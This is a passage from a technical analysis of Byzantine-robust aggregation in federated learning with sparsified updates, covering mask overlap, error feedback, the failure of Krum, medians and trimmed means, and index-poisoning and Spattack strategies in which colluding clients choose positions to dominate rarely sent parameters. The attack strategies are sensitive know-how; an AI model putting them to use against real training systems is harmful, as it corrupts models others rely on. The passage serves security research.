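With separate masks at 1%, the squared distance between opposite updates is on average only 2% larger than between identical ones (202 versus 198). Random variation in the masks can easily hide this gap. If the entries of an update to a model with 270,000 parameters follow a normal distribution, the squared distance has a standard deviation of about 4, as large as the gap itself. Most of this variation comes from the lengths of the reconstructions, since a mask that happens to include more of the large entries produces a longer reconstruction.

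At 50% density, opposite updates are three times as far apart as identical ones, and the standard deviation is at most about 0.02. An experiment at this density therefore tests a much milder form of the problem than one at 1%.

If the server left out the factor d/k, every squared distance at k/d = 1% would shrink by a factor of 10,000, but the ratios between them would stay the same. The factor therefore does not cause the distortion.

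Guarantees based on the robustness coefficient κ weaken as the distances between honest updates grow, because the squared error they permit is proportional to the updates' mean squared distance from their average. For sixteen honest clients whose updates all have length 1 and pairwise squared distances of 0.1, this mean is 0.047. Sparsification raises it to about 93 with separate masks and to 4.7 with a shared mask, so the permitted squared error grows by factors of 1,981 and 100 respectively.

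The advantage of a shared mask depends on how similar the honest updates are. For two updates of length 1 at right angles, the expected squared distance is 200 with either kind of mask. Noisy updates come close to this. In the earlier example, with noise of standard deviation 1 in each of 270,000 entries and a centre of length 260, two honest updates have a cosine similarity of about 0.2. Once scaled to length 1, they have an expected squared distance of 199.6 with separate masks and 160 with a shared one. Distances still distinguish opposite updates from unrelated ones with a shared mask, but barely do so with separate masks.

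A shared mask also preserves distances well only when the difference between two updates is spread over many entries. For normally distributed differences, the 10 in the table varies by about 0.3 from draw to draw. If the updates differ in a single entry, the server computes a difference of zero in 99 rounds out of 100 and a squared difference 10,000 times too large in the other.

The extra distance that separate masks add between honest updates shrinks as the updates do. Gupta and colleagues point out that sparsification noise grows with the gradient, and they developed a new proof because earlier analyses of momentum in Byzantine-robust training had assumed noise with a fixed upper limit. If all clients have the same data distribution and compute exact gradients, those gradients approach zero near an optimum and the extra distance disappears. If the clients' data differ, their gradients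 average to zero at the optimum, but the individual gradients remain nonzero. Separate masks with a density of 1% then multiply the differences between clients nearly a hundredfold, and a shared mask does no better at the optimum.

### How often random masks coincide

Two random masks that each select k of d positions share k²/d positions on average. For ResNet-20 with 270,000 parameters and a density of 1%, that is 2,700²/270,000 = 27 positions. Together the masks cover 5,373 positions, so their Jaccard similarity (the number of shared positions divided by the number in either mask) is 0.005. In general, random masks of density p have a Jaccard similarity of about p/(2 − p).

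| Density | Entries sent | Shared by chance | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 270 | 0.27 | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 2,700 | 27 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 27,000 | 2,700 | 0.053 |
| 50% | 135,000 | 67,500 | 0.333 |

When each client sends 0.1% of its entries, about three-quarters of client pairs have no positions in common. The server could remove the effect of the missing entries by comparing two clients only on the positions both sent, but at 1% that would leave about 27 of the 270,000 parameters to compare.

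### How far top-k masks overlap

Two clients with similar updates tend to have their largest entries in the same places, so their top-k masks overlap more than random masks would. If the entries of the two updates follow a joint normal distribution and each mask keeps 1% of them, about 64% of the positions in one mask also appear in the other at a cosine similarity of 0.95. The share falls to about 10% at a cosine of 0.5 and about 2% at 0.2, close to the 1% expected by chance. It falls so quickly because top-k keeps only the most extreme entries, where a small amount of noise can change whether an entry is selected.

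Real gradients only roughly follow this model. In *Near-Optimal Sparse Allreduce for Distributed Deep Learning*, Li and Hoefler (2022) found that a threshold calculated from a normal distribution was too high after the first few epochs (passes over the training data), so it selected far fewer entries than intended. They also report that the workers' largest entries fall in roughly the same regions of the network, and that these regions change slowly during training. This shared concentration can raise the overlap even if the workers choose independently within a region. If a tenth of the parameters contained all the large entries, two masks of density 1% would share about 10% of their positions. Li and Hoefler report that complete overlap almost never occurs in real training.

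Most measurements of mask overlap come from engineers who want to speed up training in data centres, where the "clients" are processors, called workers, with data from one common source. Overlap matters to them because it determines how sparse the combined update is. When the masks of n workers overlap little, the sum of their messages can have up to n times as many nonzero entries as a single message. *Preserving Near-Optimal Gradient Sparsification Cost for Scalable Distributed Deep Learning* (2024) calls this gradient build-up. In an experiment in *DEFT* (2023), the workers' top-k selections together covered 53.57% of all entries, enough for their positions to overlap.

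Gradient build-up gives an indirect measure of overlap. If n clients each send k entries and no two masks overlap, the sum has nk nonzero entries, and every overlap reduces this number. In *Downlink Compression Improves TopK Sparsification*, Zou, De Sterck and Liu (2022) counted the nonzero entries for 20, 50 and 100 workers using top-k with error feedback at a density of 0.1%. They trained small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two sets of small greyscale images, and split the images among the workers at random. During training, the fraction of nonzero entries approached its maximum of nk/d, so the masks became almost disjoint even though the workers' data did not differ systematically.

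That result is close to what random masks would produce. With 100 workers at a density of 0.1%, disjoint masks would cover 10% of the parameters and random ones 9.5%. The workers computed each gradient on only ten images, which makes gradients noisy. Larger batches could produce more overlap.

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *ScaleCom*, found much more overlap at the start of training. They compared the positions chosen by a single worker with those of the largest entries in the average over all workers, including what each worker had held back from earlier rounds. During the first epoch of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at a density of 0.25%, the two sets shared between 20% and 40% of their positions, compared with the 0.25% that random sets would share.

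This comparison doesn't directly measure the overlap between two workers' masks, since two workers could each share 40% of their positions with the average and none with each other. If each worker's matches were a random selection from the top positions of the average, two workers would have 4% to 16% of their positions in common there, a Jaccard similarity of roughly 0.02 to 0.09. The overlap would be somewhat higher if both tended to match on the largest entries. If the shared positions also held 4% to 16% of the squared length, two messages of length 1 with identical values at those positions would still have a squared distance of 1.7 to 1.9, compared with 2 for disjoint masks.

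The two experiments are compatible. Early in training, gradients are large and the workers agree on many of them. Later, the shared part shrinks and sampling noise increasingly determines which entries are largest. But the experiments also differ in network, dataset, density and batch size, so they do not isolate the effect of the training stage. Neither varied how much the workers' data differed. In the normal model, larger differences would reduce the overlap further by lowering the cosine similarity between updates.

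Jin and colleagues compared the masks of clients trained on CIFAR-10 images that were unevenly distributed among them. A heatmap of the Jaccard similarities showed considerable overlap between the masks, and their defence relies on that overlap to identify unusual ones.

Part of this overlap may reflect the density of the masks. The experiments use a density of 50% by default, at which two random masks have an expected Jaccard similarity of about one third. A value of 0.4 would look substantial on a heatmap but would be only slightly above chance.

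The clients in this scheme also choose their masks differently, selecting packs of parameters by the values in their local model, whereas ordinary top-k selects by the size of the proposed change. All clients start a round from the same shared model, and training usually changes a parameter by much less than its value. A parameter that starts at 0.8 might end the round at 0.79 with one client and 0.81 with another. Both would rank it among their largest, although their proposed changes, −0.01 and +0.01, have opposite signs. Masks based on the model's values can therefore overlap strongly even when masks based on the updates barely overlap. High overlap in this scheme is weak evidence that top-k masks of updates overlap at a density of 1%, and none of these experiments measures that overlap directly for clients with different data.

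### How error feedback adds to the spread

Most top-k systems use error feedback, which changes both the mask and the values. In the standard procedure, described in *Regularized Top-k* (2025), the client adds its unsent gradients from earlier rounds to the current gradient before picking its mask. A position can therefore enter the mask because its gradient is large in this round or because small gradients have built up over many rounds. When the client sends that position, the value is the sum of all its gradients since it was last sent.

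Suppose two honest clients use error feedback, and each has a gradient of 0.1 for one parameter in every round. Each client accumulates this gradient and sends the total when it reaches 0.8, which happens every eighth round. If the first client sends it in round 8 and the second in round 12, their messages differ by 0.8 at this position in both rounds, although their gradients for the parameter are always the same. If a client sent full updates, this entry would add a total of 8 × 0.1² = 0.08 to their squared lengths over eight rounds. With error feedback, it adds 0.8² = 0.64 in a single round.

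More generally, a steady gradient v that a client sends every τ rounds arrives as τv. It adds an average of τ²v²/τ = τv² per round to the squared length, τ times what it adds in full updates. If a client sent 1% of its entries per round and sent all positions equally often, it would send each position once in a hundred rounds on average, and the steady part of its squared length would grow by a factor of 100, as in rescaled rand-k. When two clients' masks are disjoint, the squared distance between their updates is the sum of their squared lengths, so it includes all of this growth.

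Sampling noise behaves differently because positive and negative values partly cancel as they accumulate. If the noise is independent from round to round and has variance σ², its sum over τ rounds has variance τσ². The client sends that sum once every τ rounds, so the average contribution per round is σ², the same as in full updates. Rescaled rand-k multiplies a single round's noise by d/k, which raises the average contribution to (d/k)σ². Error feedback therefore adds less spread than rescaled rand-k when noise makes up most of the gradient.

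Zou and colleagues measured a related gap in training without attackers. It is the difference between the combined top-k messages that the server receives and what top-k would select from the combined updates, including the entries held back. They divided this gap by the length of the average gradient step in that round. The largest ratio during training was between 4 and 25 in twelve of their thirteen runs, and 306 in the other. Typical ratios were smaller than these peaks, and the measure combines the effects of different masks and accumulated entries. The results still show that honest clients' messages can be a poor guide to the current round's average gradient.

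Accumulation can also make clients more alike. Chen and colleagues compared the held-back entries of two workers while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a density of 0.1%. The cosine similarity between the two sets rose quickly during the first 90 iterations, and the sets remained correlated for much of training. This fits the calculation above, since the steady part of the gradient adds up while the noise partly cancels.

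However, the similarity was much lower when Chen and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 1. At a high learning rate the model changes quickly, so gradients from earlier rounds soon become outdated. Chen and colleagues restored much of the similarity with a filter that shrinks each round's change to the held-back entries, in one setting to a tenth of its original size.

All workers in that experiment drew their data from the same distribution, so the steady part of the gradient was the same for everyone. In federated learning, a client whose photographs are almost all of lorries has a steady gradient that differs from other clients' gradients. Accumulation multiplies this difference by τ as well, so it reduces the relative weight of sampling noise but doesn't reduce heterogeneity.

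## What do the standard robust rules return when most entries are missing?

In an idealised example, six of twenty clients are malicious and collude. Each of the fourteen honest clients sends an update of length 1, and no two honest masks share a position. The six colluders all send the same vector of length r, on positions that no honest client uses. The server fills missing entries with zeros. The numbers for this example are calculated, not measured in an experiment.

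When two updates have disjoint masks, their squared distance is the sum of their squared lengths. This is 2 for two honest updates and 1 + r² for an honest and a malicious one. The distance between two malicious updates is zero. The honest mean has a length of 1/√14, or about 0.27, because averaging divides each client's entries by fourteen and no other client adds to them. If the honest clients had instead sent full updates of length 1, at a squared distance of 0.1 from one another, their mean would have a length of 0.98.

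### Krum returns the colluders' vector

Here Krum scores each client on its 20 − 6 − 2 = 12 nearest neighbours, excluding the client itself, as defined in *Fall of Empires* (2019). If r is at least 1, an honest client's 12 nearest neighbours are all honest, and its score is 12 × 2 = 24. A malicious client has five neighbours at distance zero and its other seven are honest, so its score is 7(1 + r²). This is lower than the honest score whenever r is below about 1.56. Below r = 1, malicious clients also count among the honest clients' neighbours, but they still score lower than honest clients. In the variant that Allouah and colleagues analyse, which counts one more neighbour, the limit on r is 1.5.

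The direction of the malicious vector does not affect this. The colluders could pick positions where all clients have similar gradients just too small to send, and reverse the signs of those gradients. The server would then apply a harmful vector nearly six times as long as the honest mean.

With the full updates, an honest client scores about 1.2. The rule selects a malicious update only if its squared distance from the honest ones is below 1.2/7, or 0.17. The malicious update then lies within 0.35 of the honest mean and can point at most about 21 degrees away from it.

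When masks are disjoint, Krum always returns the shortest update, so even a lone attacker can get its update selected by sending k tiny values. The model then hardly moves. *SpectralKrum* (2025) warns that when honest updates are dispersed, Krum may select an attacker placed at their centre. An attacker would normally need some knowledge of the honest updates to find that centre, but with disjoint masks the zero vector is almost as central as the honest mean. Its squared distance from each honest update is 1, compared with 0.93 for the mean.

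Multi-Krum does better against long vectors. If it averages the fourteen updates with the lowest scores, it excludes all six colluders when r is above 1.56 and returns exactly the honest mean. Below that limit, it keeps all six colluders and only eight honest clients, which raises the colluders' weight from 30% in a plain average to 43%.

### The geometric median stays bounded, but the bound is too large

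Under the geometric median, each update pulls on a candidate point with a force of 1, whatever its distance, and the pulls cancel at the median. The six colluders share one point, a. If the candidate sits exactly there, they can hold it against a combined pull of up to 6. The rule returns a exactly when

‖Σ (gᵢ − a)/‖gᵢ − a‖‖ ≤ 6, summed over the fourteen honest clients.

Each distance ‖gᵢ − a‖ equals √(1 + r²). The vectors gᵢ − a add up to a vector with squared length 14 + 196r², since the fourteen honest updates are at right angles to one another and to a. Squaring both sides gives

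(14 + 196r²)/(1 + r²) ≤ 36,

which holds for r² ≤ 22/160, or r up to about 0.37. At r = 0.37 the server applies a vector longer than the honest mean and discards everything that 70% of the clients sent. A plain average would have kept 70% of the honest mean and let through a malicious part of only 0.11.

For a longer malicious vector, the geometric median returns a point 0.46 away from the honest mean, in the direction of the malicious vector. The shift is no larger even for r = 1,000, so the geometric median limits the attack's effect, which the plain average does not. But 0.46 is 1.7 times the length of the honest mean. With full updates, the largest shift is 0.10, and the honest mean has length 0.98.

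### Filling the gaps with zeros stalls learning

In the idealised case, at least fourteen of the twenty values at every position are zero, so the coordinate-wise median is zero. The trimmed mean drops the six lowest and six highest values, which removes every nonzero value, and averages the eight zeros that remain. Both rules therefore return the zero vector whether or not any client is malicious, and neither the colluders nor the honest clients affect the aggregate.

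This can happen even when masks overlap. Suppose five honest clients send +0.8 for some parameter and the other fifteen clients send nothing. The trimmed mean drops all five values. It is nonzero only if at least seven clients send values of the same sign, and the median is nonzero only if at least ten do. The colluders can therefore decide which honest entries affect the result. If they also send +0.8, eleven values are positive, five of them remain after trimming, and the parameter moves by 0.5.

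Error feedback doesn't recover the lost entries, because clients delete a value from memory once they have sent it. In the earlier example, each client has a steady gradient of 0.1 and sends it as 0.8 every eighth round. If all twenty clients are honest and their turns are evenly spread, two or three send the entry in any round. Plain averaging then moves the parameter by 0.1 per round on average. The median and the trimmed mean never move it, although all the clients agree on the gradient.

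The problem is an extreme form of a known weakness. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum fail to converge on some simple convex problems where ordinary distributed training does, even with no attacker and regardless of the number of workers. One cause is skew. A power-law distribution with mean 1.5 has a median of about 1.26, so a rule that returns the middle value is systematically too low. An entry that only a quarter of the clients send is far more skewed, with a positive mean and a median of zero.

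### Leaving the gaps out hands positions to a few clients

The server can instead take the median or trimmed mean at each position over only the clients that sent a value there. In the idealised case, each honest position then has one contributor, and the server applies that client's value in full. The honest part of the result has length √14, or about 3.7, which is fourteen times that of the honest mean. The six colluders are the only contributors at their own positions, so the median returns whatever they send, and r no longer has an upper limit.

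The standard rules do little better at positions with only a handful of contributors. With four values, the median and a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end both equal the average of the middle two. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) points this out for a system of four clients, where the two rules gave almost identical results. If two of the four contributors are malicious and send −900 while the honest ones send 1.0 and 1.2, both rules return −449.5. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 contributors to withstand f malicious ones, so it needs five to withstand even one.

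A server might require a minimum number of contributors at each position. If up to six clients may be colluding, at least thirteen must send a value to guarantee that most contributors are honest. The next table shows how often twenty clients with random masks would meet each threshold, assuming that all values at a position have the same sign.

| Density | Average number of senders | At least 7 (trimmed mean with zeros) | At least 10 (median with zeros) | At least 13 (honest majority certain) |
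|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 2 | 0.2% | under 0.001% | 0% |
| 30% | 6 | 39% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 10 | 94% | 59% | 13% |

Requiring many clients to report an entry before updating it protects the model by leaving almost all of it unchanged, as filling missing entries with zeros does. If the required number is low, a small group of clients can determine an entry's update. With top-k masks, positions that many clients rank highly would meet the minimum more often, and other positions would meet it less often.

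How the server should treat a missing entry also depends on what clients send and how they choose it. Under top-k without error feedback, the server can infer that the missing value was smaller in magnitude than anything the client sent, so zero is a fair estimate. Under rand-k, the server can infer nothing about the value from its absence. In the scheme of Jin and colleagues, clients send the parameters themselves rather than changes to them, so filling a gap with zero would treat the parameter as zero, and the server has to exclude missing entries instead.

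Recommendation systems face the same choice even without compression, because a user's data covers only the items that user has bought or clicked. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a system in which the server keeps a vector for each item and clients send gradients for it. The paper applies each rule only to the users who interacted with the item, because counting missing gradients as zeros would put zeros in the majority and pull the result towards zero. Items then differ in how many attackers they can withstand. In the Steam data set of computer games, 97% of items have fewer than 200 interactions. If 5% of clients are malicious, up to 197 of them can send a gradient for the same item, enough to outnumber the honest users of most items.

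Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested two recommender systems with 1% to 15% of clients malicious, and the median often failed to protect the recommendations. On one system, with 10% malicious clients, the attack was more effective under the median than under plain averaging. When most of the clients updating an item are colluding, the median returns their value, whereas the average still dilutes it. The researchers could not apply Krum or the trimmed mean in several tests, because both rules assume a fixed number of malicious updates and that number varied from item to item.

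### Averaging neighbours first

Nearest-neighbour mixing, a preliminary step proposed by Allouah and colleagues, changes these results by averaging each update with its nearest neighbours, here thirteen of them. If r is above 1, the fourteen vectors nearest to any honest update are the honest ones. Mixing then turns all fourteen honest updates into the honest mean, and Krum, the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean all return that mean. Mixing also ends the stalling, because entries that only one client sent now appear in most of the vectors.

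A shorter malicious vector defeats this. If r is below 1, the colluders are nearer to each honest client than the other honest clients are. All twenty averages then include all six malicious updates, so all four rules return the malicious vector with a weight of 6/14, or 43%. Just below r = 1, the malicious part has a length of 0.43, compared with 0.27 for the honest mean.

With six of twenty clients malicious, the proven bound reflects little of the benefit of mixing. If f of n clients are malicious, mixing turns a coefficient κ into at most 8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1), which in this case raises Krum's bound from 10.5 to about 39. The formula gives an improvement only when there are fewer attackers.

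### The guarantee holds but rules nothing out

None of these results violates the guarantee for robust rules. The lowest possible coefficient, f/(n − 2f), is 0.75 here, and the honest updates have a mean squared distance of 13/14, or 0.93, from their mean, so the guarantee allows even the best rule a squared error of up to 0.70. The squared length of the honest mean is 0.07, so a rule that returned zero every round would have a squared error of only 0.07. A rule that returned the honest mean reversed and doubled would also meet the guarantee, with a squared error of 9/14, or 0.64.

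For the full updates, the same coefficient allows a squared error of 0.035, while the honest mean has a squared norm of 0.95. The result could therefore point at most 11 degrees away from the honest mean.

The same difficulty arises under a related definition in *FedREP* (Yang, Wang and Li, 2023), which requires a rule's expected squared error to be at most c × δ × ρ². Here c is a constant, δ bounds the share of malicious clients, and ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest updates. Going from full updates to disjoint masks raises ρ² from 0.1 to 2, so the permitted error grows twentyfold.

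They also derive the expected squared distance when masks partly overlap. It is the sum of the squared differences at shared positions, the squared values that only the first client sent, and the squared values that only the second sent. The last two parts vanish only if the masks always coincide. Updates are usually much longer than the distance between them, so even a small mismatch between masks can add a lot to that distance. Suppose two of the full updates have a squared distance of 0.1, and each client drops only positions that hold 10% of the other's squared length. Their squared distance would rise to about 0.3. The formula assumes that positions are chosen independently of their values, which is true of rand-k. Top-k selects large values, so the formula probably understates the unshared parts for top-k.

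Adding clients does not restore the guarantee. Gupta and colleagues allow the spread of the gradients to grow with the squared length of their mean, by a factor B². The best rules can then guarantee an error of order f/(n − (2 + B²)f), which is meaningful only if n exceeds (2 + B²)f. For the vectors the server receives in the idealised case, B² is 13, so n would have to exceed 90. But when the honest clients' masks are disjoint and their updates equally long, B² is always one less than the number of honest clients, so it grows as honest clients join. Even with only one malicious client, the permitted squared error equals the squared length of the honest mean, however many clients there are.

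The spectral filters described earlier do somewhat better because they measure spread by the largest eigenvalue, which here is only 1/14, one thirteenth of the total spread. A filter with a limit of 4.5 times this eigenvalue would still pass the six colluders for r up to about 1.2, and averaging would leave a malicious part of 0.36.

### How much overlap the rules need

Real masks are rarely disjoint. Let c be the inner product of any two honest updates after sparsification, with each update still scaled to length 1. Then c is 0 when the masks are disjoint and 0.95 when the updates are left full. The overlap measured early in ResNet-18 training at a density of 0.25% suggested that c is roughly 0.04 to 0.16. The colluders still use positions of their own.

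| c | Longest malicious vector that Krum returns | Largest shift of the geometric median | Length of the honest mean | Permitted squared error (κ = 0.75) relative to the squared mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 9.8 |
| 0.04 | 1.51 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 6.2 |
| 0.16 | 1.37 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | none | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

As the overlap c increases, the geometric median recovers first. Above c = 0.12, it can no longer return the malicious vector itself, and its shift is smaller than the honest mean. Krum rejects every such vector only when c exceeds 0.71. The guarantee starts to exclude the zero vector at c = 0.38 with the best possible coefficient, but only at about 0.9 with the coefficients that Allouah and colleagues prove for the four rules.

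Overlap between the clients' updates helps the coordinate-wise rules only at positions where many clients send an entry. The rules keep an entry that twelve honest clients send, but they still drop entries that matter only to a few clients with unusual data.

Findings on how much clients' masks overlap in federated learning seem to conflict. In experiments with 100 clients that sent the largest 10% or 30% of their weights, *ZeroFL* (2022) reports that the most important weights tended to be the same across clients. *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021) reports that positions often differ between users under both rand-k and top-k, and illustrates this with 30 users and a density of 10% on MNIST. The findings probably differ because clients in *ZeroFL* rank the model's weights, while those in the other paper rank gradients. The robust rules are more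 likely to fail in the second case, where the masks overlap less.

### What the experiments can separate

Jin and colleagues tested several standard rules on sparsified updates, using three image data sets and four attacks, with eight of twenty clients malicious. Accuracy under multi-Krum and the geometric median varied widely across the twelve combinations of data set and attack, often falling below 40%. Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean worked in some tests on CIFAR-10 but failed badly under inner product manipulation or scaling on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes.

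Jin and colleagues attribute these failures to honest masks that barely overlap, but their experiment is weak evidence for that cause. They tested all the standard rules at a density of 50%, where even random masks share half their positions. They tested only the new defence at other densities, between 40% and 60%, and didn't test the standard rules on full updates. The trimmed mean dropped only 10% of the values at each end, although 40% of the clients were malicious. If all twenty clients contribute to a position and the eight attackers scale their values up, six of those values survive the trimming, with or without sparsification. Disjoint masks also can't explain why a distance-based rule would accept a greatly enlarged update, because the distance between updates with disjoint masks depends only on their lengths.

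Uneven data can lower accuracy even when updates have no missing entries. Allouah and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with seventeen clients, four of them malicious, and gave the clients very different mixtures of digits. The next table gives each rule's lowest result across five attacks, where each result is the best accuracy reached during training.

| Rule | Alone | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
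|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 70% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 75% |

Training without attackers reached 98%. Sparsification could make these results worse, and the arithmetic suggests it would at densities near 1%. Measuring the effect would require testing the same rules, attacks and data at several densities, from full updates down to 1%. It would also require runs without attackers to show how much accuracy the rules lose by stalling training.

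## How can a small group of clients control a parameter by choosing which indices to send?

Suppose five of 100 clients are malicious. In one round, all five send a value for a certain parameter, but only three honest clients do. The malicious clients are 5% of all clients, but their contributor share, meaning their fraction of the clients that sent this parameter, is 5/8, or 62.5%. If every client sent a full update, this share would be 5% for every parameter, and the attackers could not change it.

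Malicious clients can choose their masks, as well as their values, to raise their share of the updates to the parameters they want to control. Jin and colleagues call this index poisoning.

### What the server divides by

Suppose the three honest clients send +0.4 and the five malicious ones send −0.4. The values add up to −0.8, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction whatever positive number the server divides by. It moves by −0.1 if the server divides by the eight contributors, and by −0.008 if the server divides by all 100 clients. The malicious values contribute −0.25 in the first case (5/8 of −0.4) and −0.02 in the second (5/100 of −0.4).

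The attackers outweigh the honest clients under both rules, but dividing by contributors moves the model 12.5 times as far. Dividing by contributors also preserves more of the honest signal. Without the attackers, it would move the parameter by +0.4, compared with +0.012 under the other rule.

System designers have good reasons to avoid the second rule. It does not work in the scheme of Jin and colleagues, whose clients send parameters instead of changes. Where clients send changes, dividing by the number of all clients slows learning for rarely sent parameters. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how common such parameters are in *Bandwidth-Aware and Overlap-Weighted Compression for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning*. Five clients with unevenly distributed data took part in each round, and at a density of 10%, half of the parameters sent had only one sender. With random masks,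 the share would be about 80%, so the top-k masks overlapped more than they would by chance.

To compensate, Tang and colleagues multiply a value by a fixed factor when only one client sends that parameter. On CIFAR-10 at a density of 1%, accuracy rose from 33% with a factor of 3 to 56% with a factor of 7, compared with 76% for uncompressed training. They did not test malicious clients. An attacker could get its own values amplified by sending parameters that no other client sends. Colluding attackers would then do better to each choose different parameters, because the server stops amplifying a value once a second client sends the same parameter.

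A server may also weight clients by the size of their data sets, as Jin and colleagues' server does. If clients report those sizes themselves, attackers can increase their weight by exaggerating. If the three honest clients in the example report 500 images each and the five malicious ones claim 5,000 each, the attackers hold 94% of the weight for that parameter instead of 62.5%.

### A bound on the damage

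Jin and colleagues derive a bound on how far index poisoning can move the model in one round. They assume that the server averages each block of parameters over the clients that sent it, with equal weights. For one block, let h be the number of honest senders, a the number of malicious senders and m the mean of the honest vectors. The server computes

(h × m + the sum of the malicious vectors)/(h + a).

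Subtracting m leaves the error that the attackers cause in this block:

1/(h + a) × Σ (w − m), summed over the a malicious vectors w.

If every malicious vector lies within a distance ε of m, this sum has length at most aε. The error in the block is therefore at most ε times a/(h + a), which is the contributor share. Squaring the errors and adding them over all blocks gives

‖poisoned model − honest model‖² ≤ ε² × Σ (contributor share of the block)².

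The sum adds the squares of the attackers' shares, so a high share in a few blocks can outweigh a low share in many. If attackers have a share of 0.05 in each of 1,000 blocks, the sum is 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5. If they have a share of 0.625 in each of only 100 blocks, it is 100 × 0.625², or about 39. This makes the permitted squared distance nearly 16 times as large, and the distance itself about four times as large.

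This is an upper bound, so it does not show that any attack does that much damage. An attack would reach the bound only if the malicious vectors in each block all lay in the same direction from m, at exactly distance ε. Colluders who knew m could arrange this by sending identical vectors. They would also need to obtain the high shares, and whether they could would depend on what the honest clients send.

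The proof has two gaps. Jin and colleagues limit the average deviation of a malicious vector to ε, but the squared error also depends on how much that deviation varies. An attacker that deviates by 100ε in one round out of a hundred and by zero in the rest has an average deviation of ε but an average squared deviation of 100ε². The result holds if ε limits every deviation, or if ε² limits the average squared deviation. The proof also compares the result with the mean of the honest senders, which does not exist for a block that only attackers sent. One could instead compare such a block with its value before the round.

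The result also depends on ε, which the attackers partly control. With full updates and plain averaging, five malicious clients could match the effect of a 62.5% share by making their deviation 12.5 times as large. Choosing positions helps them when the server clips updates or inspects their size, because they can gain influence while keeping their values at a normal size. The bound measures damage as the distance between models, which is a poor guide to the loss of accuracy.

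### Whether colluders should send the same positions

Each malicious client can send only k entries, so the colluders have to decide how to distribute their entries across the parameters. The next table shows what five colluders could achieve if the 95 honest clients used random masks. The share is for a parameter with the average number of honest senders.

| Density | Honest senders per parameter | Share if all five colluders send it | Parameters no honest client sends |
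|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95 | 5% | none |
| 50% | 47.5 | 10% | almost none |
| 10% | 9.5 | 34% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 0.95 | 84% | 38% |
| 0.1% | 0.095 | 98% | 91% |

At a density of 1%, the colluders can pick positions blindly and still hold most of the share. They do not even need to send the same ones. When a colluders meet h honest senders at a position, they add (a/(a + h))² to the sum in the bound. Dividing by the a entries they spent gives

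a/(a + h)² per malicious entry,

which is largest when a equals h. With three honest senders, three colluders add 0.083 per entry, and five add 0.078. With no honest sender, one colluder alone adds 1, while five together add only 0.2 each.

For ResNet-20 at a density of 1%, five colluders' shares of the parameters would sum to about 6,800 if they sent separate random positions, compared with about 2,000 if they all sent the same ones. The colluders' share of a parameter counts as 1 if no honest client sends it. At a density of 10%, more honest clients send each parameter, so the colluders would more than double their sum by sending the same positions instead of separate ones.

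A median over the contributors calls for a different strategy. Attackers control a parameter when they outnumber its honest senders, and any more attackers give them no further control. In the main setting of Jin and colleagues, eight of twenty clients are malicious and the density is 50%. If all masks were random, the attackers would outnumber the honest senders in about 13% of blocks. If the attackers all sent the same half of the blocks, they would outnumber the honest senders in about 81% of that half, or 40% of all blocks. Their average squared share over all blocks would stay at about 0.17, so the bound for plain averaging would hardly change, even though they would control three times as many blocks under the median.

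Jin and colleagues did not test such an attack. They tested label flipping, Gaussian noise, inner product manipulation and scaling, none of which involves choosing a mask to raise the contributor share. The noise attack might produce unusual masks as a side effect if the client selects its packs from the noise. The accuracy losses they report therefore show how the defences handle harmful values in sparse messages, but not the effect of index poisoning. *Sparsification Under Siege* also proposes filtering out clients with unusual masks, which would make it riskier for colluders to send positions that few others send.

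### Spattack: outnumbering the honest users of an item

The best experimental evidence that attackers can dominate rarely sent parameters comes from recommendation systems. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues designed a family of attacks called Spattack for systems in which clients send gradients only for the items their users have interacted with. They used three data sets:

| Data set | Users | Items | Interactions | Interactions per item |
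|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K (films) | 943 | 1,682 | 100,000 | 59 |
| MovieLens 1M (films) | 6,040 | 3,706 | 1,000,209 | 270 |
| Steam (computer games) | 3,753 | 5,134 | 114,713 | 22 |

The theoretical argument is a head count. Suppose a robust rule works as long as malicious clients make up less than a fraction b of the contributors. For an item with x honest senders, A malicious clients exceed this fraction when A/(x + A) > b, which means

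x < A(1 − b)/b.

The median has b = 1/2, so it fails on every item with fewer than A honest senders. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues assume that item popularity follows a power law, in which the probability of having x interactions is Cx^(−β). Adding up the items below the threshold shows that the attackers can break at least a fraction

1 − C/(β − 1) × (A(1 − b)/b)^(1 − β)

of all items. On Steam, where 97% of items have fewer than 200 interactions, the 197 attackers that make up 5% of clients can therefore break most items under the median.

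The share of items at risk overstates the share of recommendations at risk, since popular items matter to more users. The 3% of Steam games with at least 200 interactions account for at least 27% of all interactions. Items may also have more honest senders than interactions, because the training loss compares each item a user chose with items the user did not choose, and clients may send gradients for both.

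Spattack has four versions, which differ in what the attackers know and how many items they can poison:

- **Full knowledge, all items.** The attackers add up the honest gradients for each item, reverse the sum and divide it equally among themselves. Under plain averaging, the total is zero and the item stops learning. Under the median, the item moves in the wrong direction if the attackers outnumber its honest senders.
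- **Full knowledge, limited items.** Each attacker sends the same kind of reversed gradient, but for no more items than the most active honest user has. It draws the items at random, with popular ones more likely, so that its choices resemble those of a real user.
- **No knowledge, all items.** All attackers send the same random vector, drawn from a normal distribution, for every item.
- **No knowledge, limited items.** The attackers send random vectors but observe the same limit on the number of items.

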